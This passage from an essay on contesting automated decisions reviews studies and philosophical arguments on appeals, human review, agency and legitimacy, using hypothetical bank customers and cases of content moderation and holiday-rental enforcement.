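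The design of the appeals may also have lowered the scores. In a preliminary study, Yurrita and colleagues asked 58 people what they would want to contest in a refused home loan. Of these, 28 named the factors behind the decision or the weight the bank gave them, and 10 named the use of AI. A system that reassesses Kim's file with the same weights has no obvious way to address an objection to those weights. Many participants in the main study wanted something closer to a conversation, and 47 of the 267 asked to discuss or negotiate the decision with a person.

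### Who reviews, and on what evidence

One of Kim's two appeals allows new information but leaves the same system in charge, and the other brings in a human reviewer but allows no new information. There are reasons to value both changes. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021), a paper on the ability to contest decisions, draws on older procedural justice research in which people thought a review by someone new was fairer than one by the original decision-maker. Yurrita and colleagues report that participants in a 2022 experiment by Lyons and co-authors thought the fairest appeal was one that let people supply new information.

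If people care about both the reviewer and the evidence, the two advantages may have cancelled out in Kim's case. An appeal with both a new reviewer and new evidence might have scored higher than either appeal, but Yurrita and colleagues did not test that combination.

The difference could also come from the methods. Lyons and co-authors addressed their scenario to the participants themselves and let each of them compare all the appeals, while each of Kim's readers saw only one version. The 2022 participants also explained in their own words that new information gave them a voice. That is compatible with Kim's low scores, since a person can think one appeal gives more of a voice than another and still disagree, when asked directly, that the applicant had a say.

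People do not always care most about having a human reviewer. When Lyons and co-authors had participants trade advantages against each other, the type of review and how long it took mattered more to them than who carried it out. Among participants who read about Kim's loan application, 47 mentioned speed as something that made the process fair, partly because a quick refusal lets Kim look for a loan elsewhere. But this group overall rated it more ethical for a new human to decide the appeal than for the same system to reassess it, by about 0.8 points on the seven-point scale.

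Whether software or a person should review an appeal also depends on what went wrong. The same software could correct Ruth's case in seconds once someone had deleted the debt from her file, but an applicant whose evidence can't be entered into the software needs a person. General ratings of appeals miss this difference because people who rate them without a particular error in mind have to guess which kind of case the appeal is for.

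### A human in the first decision

Oversight made no difference to Kim's readers, which seems to conflict with the hiring experiment, where human involvement was one of the features job seekers valued most. It also seems to conflict with the readers' own comments. Across all versions, 75 readers asked for more human involvement, and 13 wanted a human to make every final decision. Yet involving the bank employee slightly lowered their ratings of the process for consistency and lack of bias.

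One possible reason is that the employee had a small role. The software always made the first prediction, and the employee looked only at cases in which it was unsure. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that people think of a decision-maker as either human or not, and that a bank like this one still counts as not human. The small role can't be the whole explanation, because in an earlier experiment they cite, a human supervised every decision and participants still thought the process no fairer.

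Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, returned to the question using the case of a city that uses software to find illegal holiday rentals. They first interviewed 21 people who let their own property to holidaymakers and were therefore subject to such enforcement. They then showed 223 online participants a scenario in which the city used software either alone or together with a human. They varied whether the software followed fixed rules or estimated probabilities, and whether its data were public.

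This time, participants thought a decision-maker that combined a human with software was more able and more benevolent than software alone. An unplanned analysis suggested they also thought it had more integrity. The mixed arrangement appeared to improve fairness ratings because people thought it had more ability and integrity. Neither the type of software nor the source of the data had a clear effect of its own.

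The two studies measured different things. The 2025 questionnaire measured what participants thought of whoever was deciding, and people are likely to rate a human as more benevolent than a computer program. The questions about Kim were about whether the steps of the process were fair, and a human decision-maker can make them seem less fair because some people associate human judgment with prejudice. The setting may also matter, since a property owner who disagrees with a city cannot take the matter to another city, whereas Kim can try another bank.

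People's preferences probably also depend on whether they see the alternatives side by side. The job seekers compared a system that included a human with one that didn't. Yurrita and colleagues cite a study by Nagtegaal in which public employees preferred a mixed decision-maker to a human one for complex tasks, but only when they could compare the two. People who are refused in real life usually see only the process used in their own case.

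### Appeals that changed nothing

*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment on social media moderation. Participants faced an unfavourable decision and had either one of several forms of appeal or none. They then rated how fair, accountable and trustworthy the process was, and how much control they felt they had. No form of appeal improved any of these ratings compared with having no appeal.

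The scenarios were hypothetical, but participants wrote appeals, so they took part more actively than Kim's readers did. *AppealMod* (2023), a paper on how volunteer moderators handle appeals, adds that these appeals could not change the unfavorable result. As in the 1990 goal-setting experiment, participants had a say only after the decision, but here it did not help.

In their appeals, some people argued that the decision was wrong. Others objected to the goal of moderating content at all, to the use of automation, or to the inconsistency of the whole system. Restoring one post does not address any of these wider objections. A student who disagreed with an experimenter's goal had a complaint that their conversation could address, while many of these users had a complaint about the platform and only a form for disputing one post. *AppealMod* also notes that many users do not know what to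 say in an appeal or how to persuade a moderator, and that many explicitly asked for a human to review their case.

*Configuration and control in social media systems* (Vaccaro, 2020), a dissertation that covers the same research, contrasts appeals with settings that let users adjust what a platform shows them. The settings made users more satisfied whether or not the settings had any effect. Appeals did not make the system seem fairer, more trustworthy or more accountable, even though users kept calling for human review. Users can assume that a setting worked, but they find out when an appeal fails.

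Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contestability For Content Moderation*, then asked people what they wanted instead. They held nine design workshops with 33 people from groups that moderation had harmed in the past (people of colour, LGBTQ+ users and artists). About two-thirds of the participants had been through moderation themselves or knew of a friend's case. Their proposals went well beyond an appeal button and included more representation for groups like theirs, better communication from the platform, and more compassion in how it deals with users. The workshops cannot show whether these changes would make anyone accept an adverse decision.

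### Legitimacy and agreement

Fairness ratings are only indirect evidence about legitimacy. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) measured legitimacy directly in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, but they varied who made the decision and did not test appeals. They surveyed 93 US Facebook users, who judged decisions about other people's posts.

The researchers collected 58 posts that might break Facebook's rules on violence, hate speech or misinformation. They asked a separate group of 56 users whether each post should come down, and kept nine on which they disagreed. Each participant in the main study then saw four decisions to remove a post or leave it up. The researchers picked each outcome at random and attributed each decision to a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. The participants learned only at the end that the decisions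 were not real.

After each decision, participants answered five questions on scales from 1 to 5: whether they were satisfied with how the decision was handled, whether they trusted the process, whether the process could be fair and impartial, whether Facebook should keep using it, and whether it should have the authority to decide. Total scores could vary by 20 points. The last two questions come closest to measuring legitimacy, because someone can dislike a decision and still think the right body made it.

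The expert panel scored about 1.8 points higher on legitimacy than the algorithm and 1.7 points higher than the jury. The contractor's score did not differ reliably from any of the others. Participants who strongly agreed with what happened to the post gave scores about 7.4 points higher than those who strongly disagreed, roughly four times the gap between the expert panel and the algorithm. Agreement alone accounted for 27% of the variation in legitimacy scores.

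Pan and colleagues also found no sign that a better process softened the effect of disagreement. The case for appeals rests heavily on the idea that fair procedure reconciles people to decisions they dislike, and the samples that Brockner and Wiesenfeld combined did show such a pattern. The moderation study is too small to overturn that result and could have missed a modest effect. Its participants also read only a short description of each process, which gave them little reason to be impressed by any of them.

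Just over half of the participants chose the algorithm as the most impartial of the four decision-makers, but they were divided on whether to trust it. 30% chose it as the most trustworthy and 34% as the least. Among the 28 who trusted it most, a few attached conditions, and about two wanted to be able to appeal to a human.

Appeals would not end disagreement over whether posts like these should stay up. If users are evenly split, a successful appeal pleases one half and annoys the other. But few people besides Ruth care whether she gets her loan, so the moderation result applies better to decisions that the public argues about than to private refusals.

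### Why an appeal helped Kim's bank and not the platform

The simplest difference between the two appeal experiments is that Kim's readers never learned how the appeal ended. They rated a process with an appeal still available, while the people in the moderation experiment had written their appeals and were left with the same bad result. A bank that offers an appeal may win approval from everyone who hears of it, then lose it among the applicants who appeal and fail. Daniel, who proved his point and was refused again, is one of those applicants, so we can learn little about him from the results for Kim's bank.

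*Fair and Responsible AI* describes an experiment by Lee and co-authors in which software divided goods within a group. This was the one setting where participants clearly could change the outcome, and they thought it was fairer when they could correct or appeal the division. Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, who cite the same research, add that contesting the division made people see the limits that any division would have faced. This suggests a third possible reason for valuing an appeal, besides correcting mistakes and showing respect, which is that people who try to improve a decision may learn why it was hard to improve. Ruth would not learn this from a bank that did not explain its reasoning.

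Yurrita and colleagues had participants judge a bank's treatment of a stranger, Kim, to avoid outcome bias, the tendency to judge a process more kindly when it gives you what you want. They accept that participants who had been refused a loan themselves might have reacted differently. Outcome bias alone would lower ratings of the bank equally with and without an appeal, leaving the gap between them unchanged. Brockner and Wiesenfeld's finding implies that the gap would widen, since people the bank had refused would care more about procedure. Vaccaro and colleagues' result suggests it would narrow, at least when appeals fail. The study does not show which effect would be stronger, and its participants were English speakers from richer countries who judged only one kind of decision.

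Kim's bank was also fictional, so no one had a history with it. Facebook users judge its appeals after years of experience with the company, and the title of Vaccaro and colleagues' paper gives one user's conclusion. In the legitimacy survey, a quarter of the participants thought that paid contractors would carry out the platform's own agenda, and 16% worried that the platform could build its biases into the algorithm. For people with these concerns, an appeal to the platform goes back to the party that caused the problem. Neither experiment compared the same appeal from a trusted and a distrusted organisation, which would show how much of the difference comes from reputation.

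Distrust of this kind may be reasonable. Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues recount the case of Lance Brown Eyes, whose account Facebook suspended under a rule that users must go by their real names. The software enforcing the rule repeatedly suspended Native American users with surnames like his. Many appealed, and Brown Eyes got his name back, but Facebook changed how it made these decisions only after users took the story to the press.

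## Agency as felt control and as the power to act

Writers on automated decisions use the word "agency" for three things. Felt control is a person's sense of being able to influence what happens to them. The power to change a decision is the ability to get a particular result reversed, whether or not the person realises they have it. Planning capacity is the ability to organise one's life over years under rules that one can understand and get corrected. Lance Brown Eyes had the second but not the third. He got Facebook to reverse one decision, but neither he nor other users with similar surnames could rely on the rule behind it.

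Ruth could have any one of these without the others. Suppose the bank gives her an hour with a sympathetic adviser, who photographs her receipt and promises to pass it on. The adviser has no access to the credit file, and nobody reads what advisers pass on. Ruth goes home feeling that she has taken charge, but the refusal will stand, and she can't prepare for a second application because she still doesn't know what the software looks at.

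Now suppose the bank offers her nothing, but an ombudsman reverses every refusal that depends on a debt the customer has already paid. One letter to the ombudsman would get Ruth her loan, but she believes nobody answers such letters, so she feels powerless. The bank also changes its criteria every few months without notice, so she cannot plan next year's business around borrowing from it.

Or the bank might publish its criteria, announce changes a year ahead and correct its records within a month of receiving proof, but never reopen a refusal. Ruth cannot get her van this spring, and she may well feel helpless. But she can plan for next spring, because she knows the bank will approve her if her finances stay as they are.

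A good appeal would give her all of these at once, which may be why people rarely separate them. But evidence about one isn't necessarily evidence about another. For example, the low influence scores that readers gave Kim's appeals are evidence about felt control, and only second-hand evidence.

### Planning around a decision

The philosophical arguments mostly concern people's capacity to plan. Huang and Grote summarise one that Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020) gave in defence of recourse. People pursue their goals over long periods, and one goal is often a means to others. Ruth wants the loan to buy the van, the van to take jobs in the next town, and the jobs to pay for an apprentice. She can carry out a plan like this only if the institutions she depends on are regular, understandable and open to correction. Recourse gives her advice she can act on, and so a reason to trust that she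 can avoid another refusal. If she then gets the loan, it is through her own efforts and not by accident.

This argument is about future decisions, but part of it also applies to challenging past ones. Ruth has already paid the debt, as the bank would advise. That advice is only useful if the payment is recorded in her file, or if someone will correct the file when it isn't. Otherwise she can follow the rules and still depend on luck. Anyone who values recourse because it helps people plan therefore has a reason to want mistakes corrected too. If the refusal had rested on Ruth's race, no advice could have helped her plan.

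The argument does not quite establish a right to have the old decision changed. If a bank corrects its records but never reopens its refusal, Ruth loses a year but still gets much of what she needs to plan. The argument also doesn't help someone whose plans no longer depend on the decision. Proving that an employer's software misread her application would not help a job seeker plan if she has since found better work, though she may still want the employer to admit the mistake.

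Appeals can also upset other people's plans. If a rejected applicant wins an appeal after the employer has hired someone else, the new employee can no longer count on the job. Lending seldom raises this problem, because Ruth's loan takes nothing from another customer. Where places are scarce, protecting people's plans is a reason to set short deadlines for appeals, or to use remedies such as compensation that leave the other person in place.

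### Informed self-advocacy

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) defends an interest she calls informed self-advocacy, which concerns both past and future decisions. It consists of people's ability to represent their interests and values to those who make the rules, to adjust their behaviour to the rules in order to reach their goals (which is all she means by "agency"), and to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Josef K., the hero of Kafka's *The Trial*, has none of these abilities. The authorities arrest and execute him without telling him the charge or the rules, so he can neither avoid punishment by obeying the rules nor appeal against it.

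Following another philosopher, T. M. Scanlon, Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on the discretion of decision-makers. A limit qualifies as a right if it protects a weighty and widespread interest under threat, protects it better than the alternatives would, and imposes costs that nobody could reasonably reject. Her argument runs as follows:

1. People cannot realistically avoid some institutions that have power over them. These include private institutions that distribute goods that matter to justice, because people lose too much by staying out.
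2. The people in charge of these institutions set the rules and apply them with some discretion, and they know little about the interests of those affected. They can therefore decide unfairly or for the wrong reasons.
3. This power is legitimate and fair only if the people subject to it can adjust to the rules and correct mistakes.
4. Complicated rules and opaque software threaten these abilities.
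5. Explanations protect these abilities better than other kinds of information do.
6. Decision-makers can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.

Vredenburgh concludes that people have a right to explanation. A right to challenge would need its own argument about whether it is necessary and what burdens it would impose. Her view that explanations and appeals are of little use without each other is the beginning of one.

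She also argues that it is rational to plan far ahead only if you are reasonably confident that you can correct mistakes and that systemic unfairness won't cut your plans short.

One could object that people plan around many risks they cannot correct. Ruth buys tools even though she can't reverse a bad summer. If the bank wrongly refused only one good applicant in a thousand, she could plan with confidence without an appeal. If the bank's own staff reliably found and fixed its errors, she wouldn't need to find them herself, since for planning it matters that somebody corrects mistakes, not necessarily Ruth.

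The best reply appeals to accountability instead. Nobody decides that a summer will be bad, but the refusal comes from an organisation that has power over Ruth and may misuse it, so she has a reason to want a check that doesn't depend on the bank's goodwill. This reply is strong if the bank has something to hide, and weaker if independent auditors inspect it every month.

Another objection is that Ruth can try a different bank. Vredenburgh accepts that alternatives reduce what decision-makers owe. If the law required banks to use several credit-scoring models, she suggests, detailed explanations of any one of them would matter less. Alternatives help an applicant whom one model scores wrongly, but they do much less for Ruth, because another bank that reads the same credit file will find the same unpaid debt.

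Huang and Grote note that some critics doubt that self-advocacy alone can support a right to explanation. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), whose paper the research group MINT summarises, argue that such a general right is often unnecessary or unfeasible. Someone who agrees with them can still think that Ruth should be able to get the debt removed.

### Wanting a reviewer one can influence

These arguments explain why people should have agency, but not which kind they want. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, tried to explain why people generally prefer a human to software to review automated decisions. They theorised that people subject to these decisions want control over the process to improve their chances of a favourable outcome, and expect a human to be easier to influence.

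In an online study, people with a greater desire for control over their lives more strongly preferred human review. Interaction with the reviewer also mattered, because it let people influence the reviewer and ensured understanding.

This is close to Thibaut and Walker's explanation of why disputants want control over their case. As with the job seekers, though, people may want a favourable outcome more than a correct one. Ruth might prefer a human reviewer because a human will look at her receipt, while an applicant who does owe $2,000 might prefer one because a human might feel sorry for him. Their preferences look identical in a survey, but only Ruth's gives the bank a good reason to provide a human reviewer. Participants also already differed in their desire for control when they entered the study, so some other difference between them could explain part of the pattern.

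The preference depends on a belief about human reviewers that may be false. If Sarra is right that employees find it safer to confirm what the software decided, a human reviewer would make Ruth feel more in control without giving her more power to change the refusal. To find out, researchers would have to send the same wrongly decided cases to human and automated reviewers and count how many each reverses.

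### Giving up control for a better result

People don't always insist on control. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) reports three experiments in which participants chose whether an algorithm or a human expert would make a decision for them. The abstract gives a total of 841 participants, but the three samples (211, 210 and 210) add up to 631.

The researchers randomly varied whether each option gave advice that participants could reject or carried out the decision automatically. They also randomly varied the expected results. In the first experiment, participants imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income, for an estimated return of either 3% or 21%. In the second, they had a real £1 to invest, with the same two estimates. In the third, they imagined using a dating service that matched people with either 75% or 95% accuracy. They then rated their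 preference on a seven-point scale from "definitely the expert" to "definitely the algorithm".

The table shows how much of the total variation in preferences went with each feature. (Kim's figures left out the variation due to other features, so the two sets are not directly comparable.)

| Experiment | Better results from the algorithm | Better results from the human | Final say with the algorithm | Final say with the human |
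|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investing, imagined | 0.255 | 0.201 | 0.014 | 0.020 |
| Investing, real £1 | 0.248 | 0.214 | 0.005 | under 0.001 |
| Dating, imagined | 0.101 | 0.075 | 0.148 | 0.133 |

In the imagined investment, the higher return moved the average answer 2.4 points towards the algorithm, and the final say moved it 0.5 points. With real money, the final say made no detectable difference. In dating, the final say moved the average answer 1.7 points, and better accuracy moved it 1.3. By a rough calculation, raising a dating algorithm's accuracy from 75% to 95% while taking away the final say would have moved the average answer about 0.4 points away from the algorithm. The equivalent change in the imagined investment would have moved it about 1.9 points towards the algorithm.

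Schaap and colleagues take the second experiment as evidence that control doesn't matter when the stakes are real. That seems too strong, because the participants were investing a pound that the researchers had given them, and the two estimated returns differed by only 18 pence. People might be less willing to give up the final say if they were investing their own savings.

The experiments also differ from a refused loan. Participants were choosing someone to act for them, and both wanted a profit, whereas Ruth's bank decides in its own interest. An appeal also comes after the decision and leaves the final say with the reviewer. So the results show what people will give up to control a decision in advance, but not whether they would give up the chance to correct a wrong one. Someone who readily hands over a decision might want the chance to appeal it even more.

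Participants showed no general dislike of algorithms either, although they leaned slightly towards the human in dating. Other surveys have had similar results. *Worse Than Human?* (2022), a law review article, argues that people prefer algorithms to humans for decisions about them in a range of common situations, particularly when the algorithm has a practical advantage. Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers* reports on a survey that assigned people to a human or an algorithm and let them switch, and 52.2% chose the algorithm. Although the majority is narrow, it suggests that a wish to challenge automated decisions is more than a dislike of machines.

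Control can also make results worse, even when people both feel in control and have real power over the decision. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2022) reports an online experiment in which 66% of participants preferred an algorithm's recommendations to equally accurate human ones when they delegated the decision fully. The share rose by 7 percentage points when they could adjust the recommendations. A later version of the paper (Sele and Chugunova, 2023) reports that these adjustments lowered the quality of the final decisions on average, and that participants were less likely to intervene when a recommendation was among the least accurate. Ruth is in a better position than these participants because she knows about a payment that is missing from the software's data.

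### What landlords wanted from the city

*Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) examines in more detail what people would need to contest a decision. Like the 2025 experiment on human involvement, it concerns holiday-rental enforcement, and it draws on interviews with 21 landlords about Amsterdam's software. When a neighbour or rental platform reported an address, the software was supposed to estimate the probability that the owner was letting it illegally, and city staff would then decide whether to investigate. The city proposed the software in 2019, but the pandemic delayed data collection, and it was still not in use by January 2024. The interviewees were therefore reacting to an imagined accusation. Nine of the homes were in the Netherlands, and the others were elsewhere in Europe and in North America.

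Each interviewee read a letter, adapted to their own city, which stated that they had rented out their home illegally. It warned of a penalty of up to €21,750 and gave them six weeks to object by telephone. They then read an information sheet about the software, including the features that had raised their risk score, such as the street, the size of the home and whether the report was anonymous.

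All 21 interviewees wanted to know first why the software had flagged them, and they could not learn this from the list of features. "Tell me the things I have actually missed," one said. The features might explain why an inspector should visit the address, but they don't show that the owner broke a rule. An owner with a licence could produce it, but one who had never let the home would find it much harder to prove that. Only in that situation did some interviewees start to question the software itself.

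Interviewees who knew little about AI mostly had no interest in how the model worked, because they couldn't see how to use this in an objection. Those who had worked on fairness in AI wanted to examine the model, the data and how the city had developed the system. The same information sheet would therefore give some owners more power to challenge a decision than others, depending on what they already knew.

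The interviewees also wanted help with the challenge. They generally preferred a human reviewer, and many thought the reviewer should understand AI and be willing to listen. A few described the process as a fight. Many asked for an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge who could question the city on their behalf. They thought challenging the software as a group was more realistic, since people with similar cases could compare them and find recurring errors.

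Finally, they wanted someone to be answerable for mistakes. One wanted city employees to challenge the software's result before sending a letter. Another said the city should take responsibility towards the citizen even if a contractor had built the software. Some, however, assumed that a public authority would already have checked its data.

Yurrita and colleagues conclude that the interviewees' capacity to contest depended on other people as well as on their own self-determination. All the interviewees had at least a bachelor's degree, and they talked through the material with a researcher for about an hour. A few admitted that they wouldn't have read the information sheet otherwise. People with less education and nobody to ask would probably need more support than this group did when they receive a real letter.

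### Who does the work of finding the error

The interviewees agreed that correcting the software's mistakes was not their responsibility. Many objected to having to prove their innocence, and a few wanted compensation for the time it would take. KPMG's forum did not want to leave this burden with victims, and it is a serious objection to relying on a right to challenge.

The cost also determines which mistakes come to light. Someone who acts only on expected gain will challenge a decision if

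p × g > c

where p is the chance of success, g is the value of winning and c is the cost of the challenge. Suppose that a challenge takes ten hours and that Ruth values her time at $40 an hour, so c is $400. If the loan is worth $3,000 to her and she expects an even chance of winning, p × g is $1,500 and she goes ahead. Another customer wanted a small loan that was worth $200 to him. For him p × g is $100, so he lets an equally mistaken refusal stand. The bank never hears about it, and its count of successful appeals makes the software look better than it is.

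Vredenburgh accepts that people have other things to do with their lives than represent themselves to every institution that affects them, but replies that decision-makers can support them. She argues for free experts and advocates, modelled on welfare caseworkers. When Indiana automated its decisions on welfare eligibility, people received notices that accused them of "failure to cooperate". A state senator pointed out that they could previously have called their caseworker to ask which document or signature was missing, and now had nobody to call.

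If an adviser cut the work from ten hours to two, c would fall to $80 and the second customer would challenge his refusal as well. Advisers can also notice patterns across cases. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, a young man with bipolar disorder who applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013 with employers that used personality tests. All of the employers rejected him. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the federal agency responsible for equal employment. Most people in Behm's position don't have a lawyer in the family and would never have complained, but an adviser who heard from many of them could see that the same tests kept screening them out.

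Vredenburgh thinks that decision-makers can afford this, partly because an adviser mainly needs to know how an institution works, not the details of every case. Where less is at stake, she would let AI systems answer people's questions and keep human advisers for those who need to appeal. She does not discuss whether an adviser paid by the bank would be independent enough to help customers challenge it. Many of the landlords wanted a third party because they wanted that independence.

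Support also helps only people who ask for it, and not everyone has time to ask. Huang and Grote report that some philosophers defend recourse because it gives people real options in life. By that standard, an appeal that Ruth has no time to file is hardly an option.

Support doesn't fully answer the landlords' complaint either, because a person with an excellent adviser still has to spend time on someone else's mistake. It would be fairer to give each task to whoever can do it most easily. Ruth should produce the receipt. The bank is better placed to notice that dozens of its customers have disputed debts reported by the same lender, and to stop relying on that lender's reports before it refuses anyone else. US discrimination law already shifts some of the work in this way, as Vredenburgh notes. When an employer's hiring figures show a troubling pattern, the employer has to justify its hiring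 practice, and no single applicant has to prove what went wrong in her own case.

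## Whether acceptance makes a system legitimate

Suppose that Ruth's bank pays for independent advisers, answers objections within a week and stops relying on lenders that report false debts. Its customers, including many whom it refuses, come to accept the way it decides. Their acceptance is a fact about what they believe, and it does not by itself establish that the bank is entitled to decide by software.

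Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that an authority is legitimate. Tyler found that people comply with authorities because they regard them and their procedures as proper, not only because the results benefit them. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) also uses "legitimacy" in this sense. The belief can differ between groups, and a scandal can quickly destroy it.

Enoch's *On Estlund's democratic authority* sets out the philosopher David Estlund's definition of normative legitimacy. A state is legitimate if the process that produced its commands makes it permissible for the state to issue and enforce them. Authority is the further power to create duties. A city could be permitted to collect a fine from a landlord even if the landlord had no moral duty to pay it. Neither definition mentions what the landlord thinks of the fine.

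The argument from acceptance to legitimacy has two premises:

1. If people can challenge a system's decisions, they will accept the system.
2. If people accept a system, it is legitimate.

The evidence for premise 1 is mixed, since an appeal improved opinions of Kim's bank but not of a social media platform. Premise 2 has a deeper problem. If "legitimate" means perceived legitimacy, the premise is true by definition, and the argument shows only that people believe the system is legitimate. If it means normative legitimacy, the premise is false in some clear cases. Abiri describes a study by Fu, Xu and Zhang (2021) in which respondents in China saw policies, including censorship of online speech, as more legitimate when they had a legal form, even without guaranteed rights or independent courts. Few people would conclude that the legal form made the censorship rightful.

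Defenders of a right to challenge can drop premise 2 and argue that the chance to challenge makes a system more legitimate in itself, whatever people feel about it. Solum, Binns and Lazar each offer a way to argue this, although Lazar's argument supports a somewhat different right.

### Mistakes that still bind

In *Procedural Justice*, Solum (2004) asks how a court can bind people to a judgment they know is wrong. The view that only outcomes matter can't explain this, because it bases a judgment's authority on the court having applied the law correctly. Courts can't avoid mistakes altogether, and Solum observes that even a perfectly accurate system would be monstrously unfair if every dispute took up the parties' whole lives.

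Mistaken judgments still have a job to do. A judgment guides what people do afterwards: the loser pays, or an employer withholds part of the loser's wages. If everyone who thought a judgment wrong could ignore it, few disputes would end, because losers are partial to their own side. Solum's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Any procedure that a society can afford will make some mistakes.
2. People sometimes have to treat even a mistaken decision as binding.
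3. A mistaken decision cannot owe its authority to being correct, so its authority must come from the procedure.
4. A procedure can confer this authority only if it strikes a reasonable balance between accuracy and cost, and gives the people it binds a meaningful opportunity to take part.

Solum calls this conclusion the participatory legitimacy thesis and qualifies it with "usually" and "if feasible". Participation requires at least notice and an opportunity to be heard. The thesis allows automation as long as people get that opportunity before a decision finally binds them. A city could let software propose a fine, for example, if the person fined could object before having to pay.

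Premise 4 is the weak point. Someone could accept the first three premises and still hold that a procedure has authority because it is the most accurate one we can afford. If the city wrongly fined an owner, she would then have to pay because any other affordable system would make more mistakes. On this view, letting her take part matters only if it improves accuracy.

Solum denies that the value of participation reduces to its effects on accuracy and cost. One argument for this view is that the wrongly fined owner bears the cost of a mistake so that everyone else can have an affordable system, and the city owes her at least a hearing in return. This resembles the standing account, but it concerns what she is owed rather than what she feels. It won't persuade someone who thinks a hearing that never improves a decision is a waste of her time.

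The thesis applies less directly to Ruth's loan refusal, which gives her nothing to obey. Solum developed the thesis for civil courts, whose judgments require people to do things. It fits fines, benefit cuts and demands for repayment much better.

### Reasons that strangers can accept

*Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2017) begins with a bank refusing a customer a loan. For Binns, a bank is accountable to a customer if it must justify its conduct to her and may face a sanction if she finds the justification inadequate. This raises a dilemma over whose standards should prevail. If the bank's do, the process becomes a formality, but if the customer's do, anyone with unusual standards can block even the most accurate and ethically careful system.

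Binns answers with public reason, the requirement in political philosophy that people justify the rules they impose on one another by principles that all reasonable members of society could accept. Binns argues that automated decisions always rest on assumptions about evidence and fairness, that reasonable people disagree about many of these, and that it is wrong to subject people to power on grounds they could reasonably reject. A decision-maker must therefore be able to defend its system by principles that all reasonable people could accept.

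Some online lenders, for instance, have considered how fast applicants scroll through a website and whether they use capital letters correctly. If people can reasonably hold that a mere correlation is a poor ground for refusing credit, the lender needs a better defence than that these habits predict repayment. The requirement also limits what applicants can demand. Suppose landlords used to favour tenants of one religion, and a rental agency removes this bias from its software. A tenant who loses the advantage may be angry, but has no complaint that others need accept.

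Challenges help here because they force the decision-maker to state its reasons and let someone test them. Binns considers the objection that challenges are redundant because democratic legislation already reflects public reason. He replies that legislators can't foresee every system, and that a firm may not discover it is breaking the law until it has to spell out its system's goals and limits.

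A more serious objection is that common principles are often too general to settle a dispute. They rule out refusing Ruth because of a debt she doesn't owe, but they don't determine whether a bank's approval threshold should be 85% or 90%, because reasonable people can defend either. Binns deliberately leaves the content of the principles open, so someone still has to decide which objections are reasonable. If the bank decides, its own standards prevail again. The argument therefore seems to need an independent reviewer, which Binns does not supply.

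### Explaining power to the public

*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) starts with power, meaning the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same to you. To govern is to settle, implement and enforce the norms that determine how an institution functions. Lazar thinks governments and technology companies increasingly govern through software. One example is COMPAS, a program American courts use in decisions about pretrial detention. The head of the company that makes it could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt a different notion of fairness.

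Lazar argues from there to a duty:

1. Power over others is in tension with individual liberty, with people's equal standing and with collective self-determination, even when its holders use it well.
2. Power is therefore permissible only if its holders have proper authority and follow legitimate procedures.
3. When the power is a power to govern, reasonably competent members of the community must be able to find out whether it meets these conditions.
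4. They can find out only if the powerful explain how they decide.

Lazar uses "liberty" to mean protection from wrongful interference and the risk of it, not the more demanding ideal of non-domination, which would remove even the possibility of such interference.

For Lazar, feeling that you understand is not enough, since followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory no doubt think they understand American politics. A friendly letter that made Ruth feel well informed would be inadequate if it misled her. A truthful letter wouldn't be enough either, because the duty is owed to the political community and not to the person refused. Lazar regards *The Right to Explanation*, which defends what individuals are owed, as complementary. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarises the argument as requiring those who govern by software to show that their training data are appropriate evidence,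 that their process is robust and that it can make the right decisions for the right reasons.

A bank could publish all this without letting anyone appeal. Lazar's argument therefore supports a public right to know more directly than it supports a personal right to challenge decisions. It supports challenges indirectly if reviewers publish their findings, because the community can then learn from Ruth's case how the bank treats people like her.

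Brinkmann (2023) gives a reason to doubt premise 3, arguing in *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy* that a government can be legitimate or illegitimate even when people of average ability are in no position to know which. This sounds wrong in some cases. Brinkmann admits that it is troubling for a country to conscript a man into a war that is just only for reasons its leaders keep secret.

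But Brinkmann also describes Smith, a talented working-class student of colour at a prejudiced college. His tutors support him less than they support his classmates, his classmates belittle him, and he eventually drops out. Everyone, including Smith, concludes that he lacked talent. The dean sees the tutors' harshness as "tough love" and the insults as banter. The college has treated Smith unjustly, and hardly anyone there can tell. If such hidden injustice bears on legitimacy, people may be unable to judge legitimacy even when nobody refuses them an explanation.

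Figures on how other students from his background fared might have shown Smith a pattern that he couldn't see alone. They would help less with the dean, who already has many of the facts and misreads them. An explanation makes it easier to check power, but the people checking may still reach the wrong answer.

### Three systems to test the arguments

Suppose the bank sets up an appeals desk whose staff reply within a week, listen patiently and thank customers for their documents, but cannot reverse a refusal. Customers like the desk, perhaps partly because it gives them false hope. *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* (Hildreth, Moore and Blader, 2014) found that having voice makes people think they will get what they want.

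All three arguments count against this desk. Customers have no meaningful way to take part, the bank's standards always prevail, and the public wrongly believes that someone is checking the software. The important question is whether a reviewer could have reversed a refusal. The desk never reverses any, but that doesn't settle the question, because a bank with perfect records wouldn't either. Outsiders can't easily tell the two cases apart, but they can estimate how many reversals to expect. If 500 customers appeal in a year and even 2% of their cases contain an error that should change the result, a working review would reverse about ten refusals.

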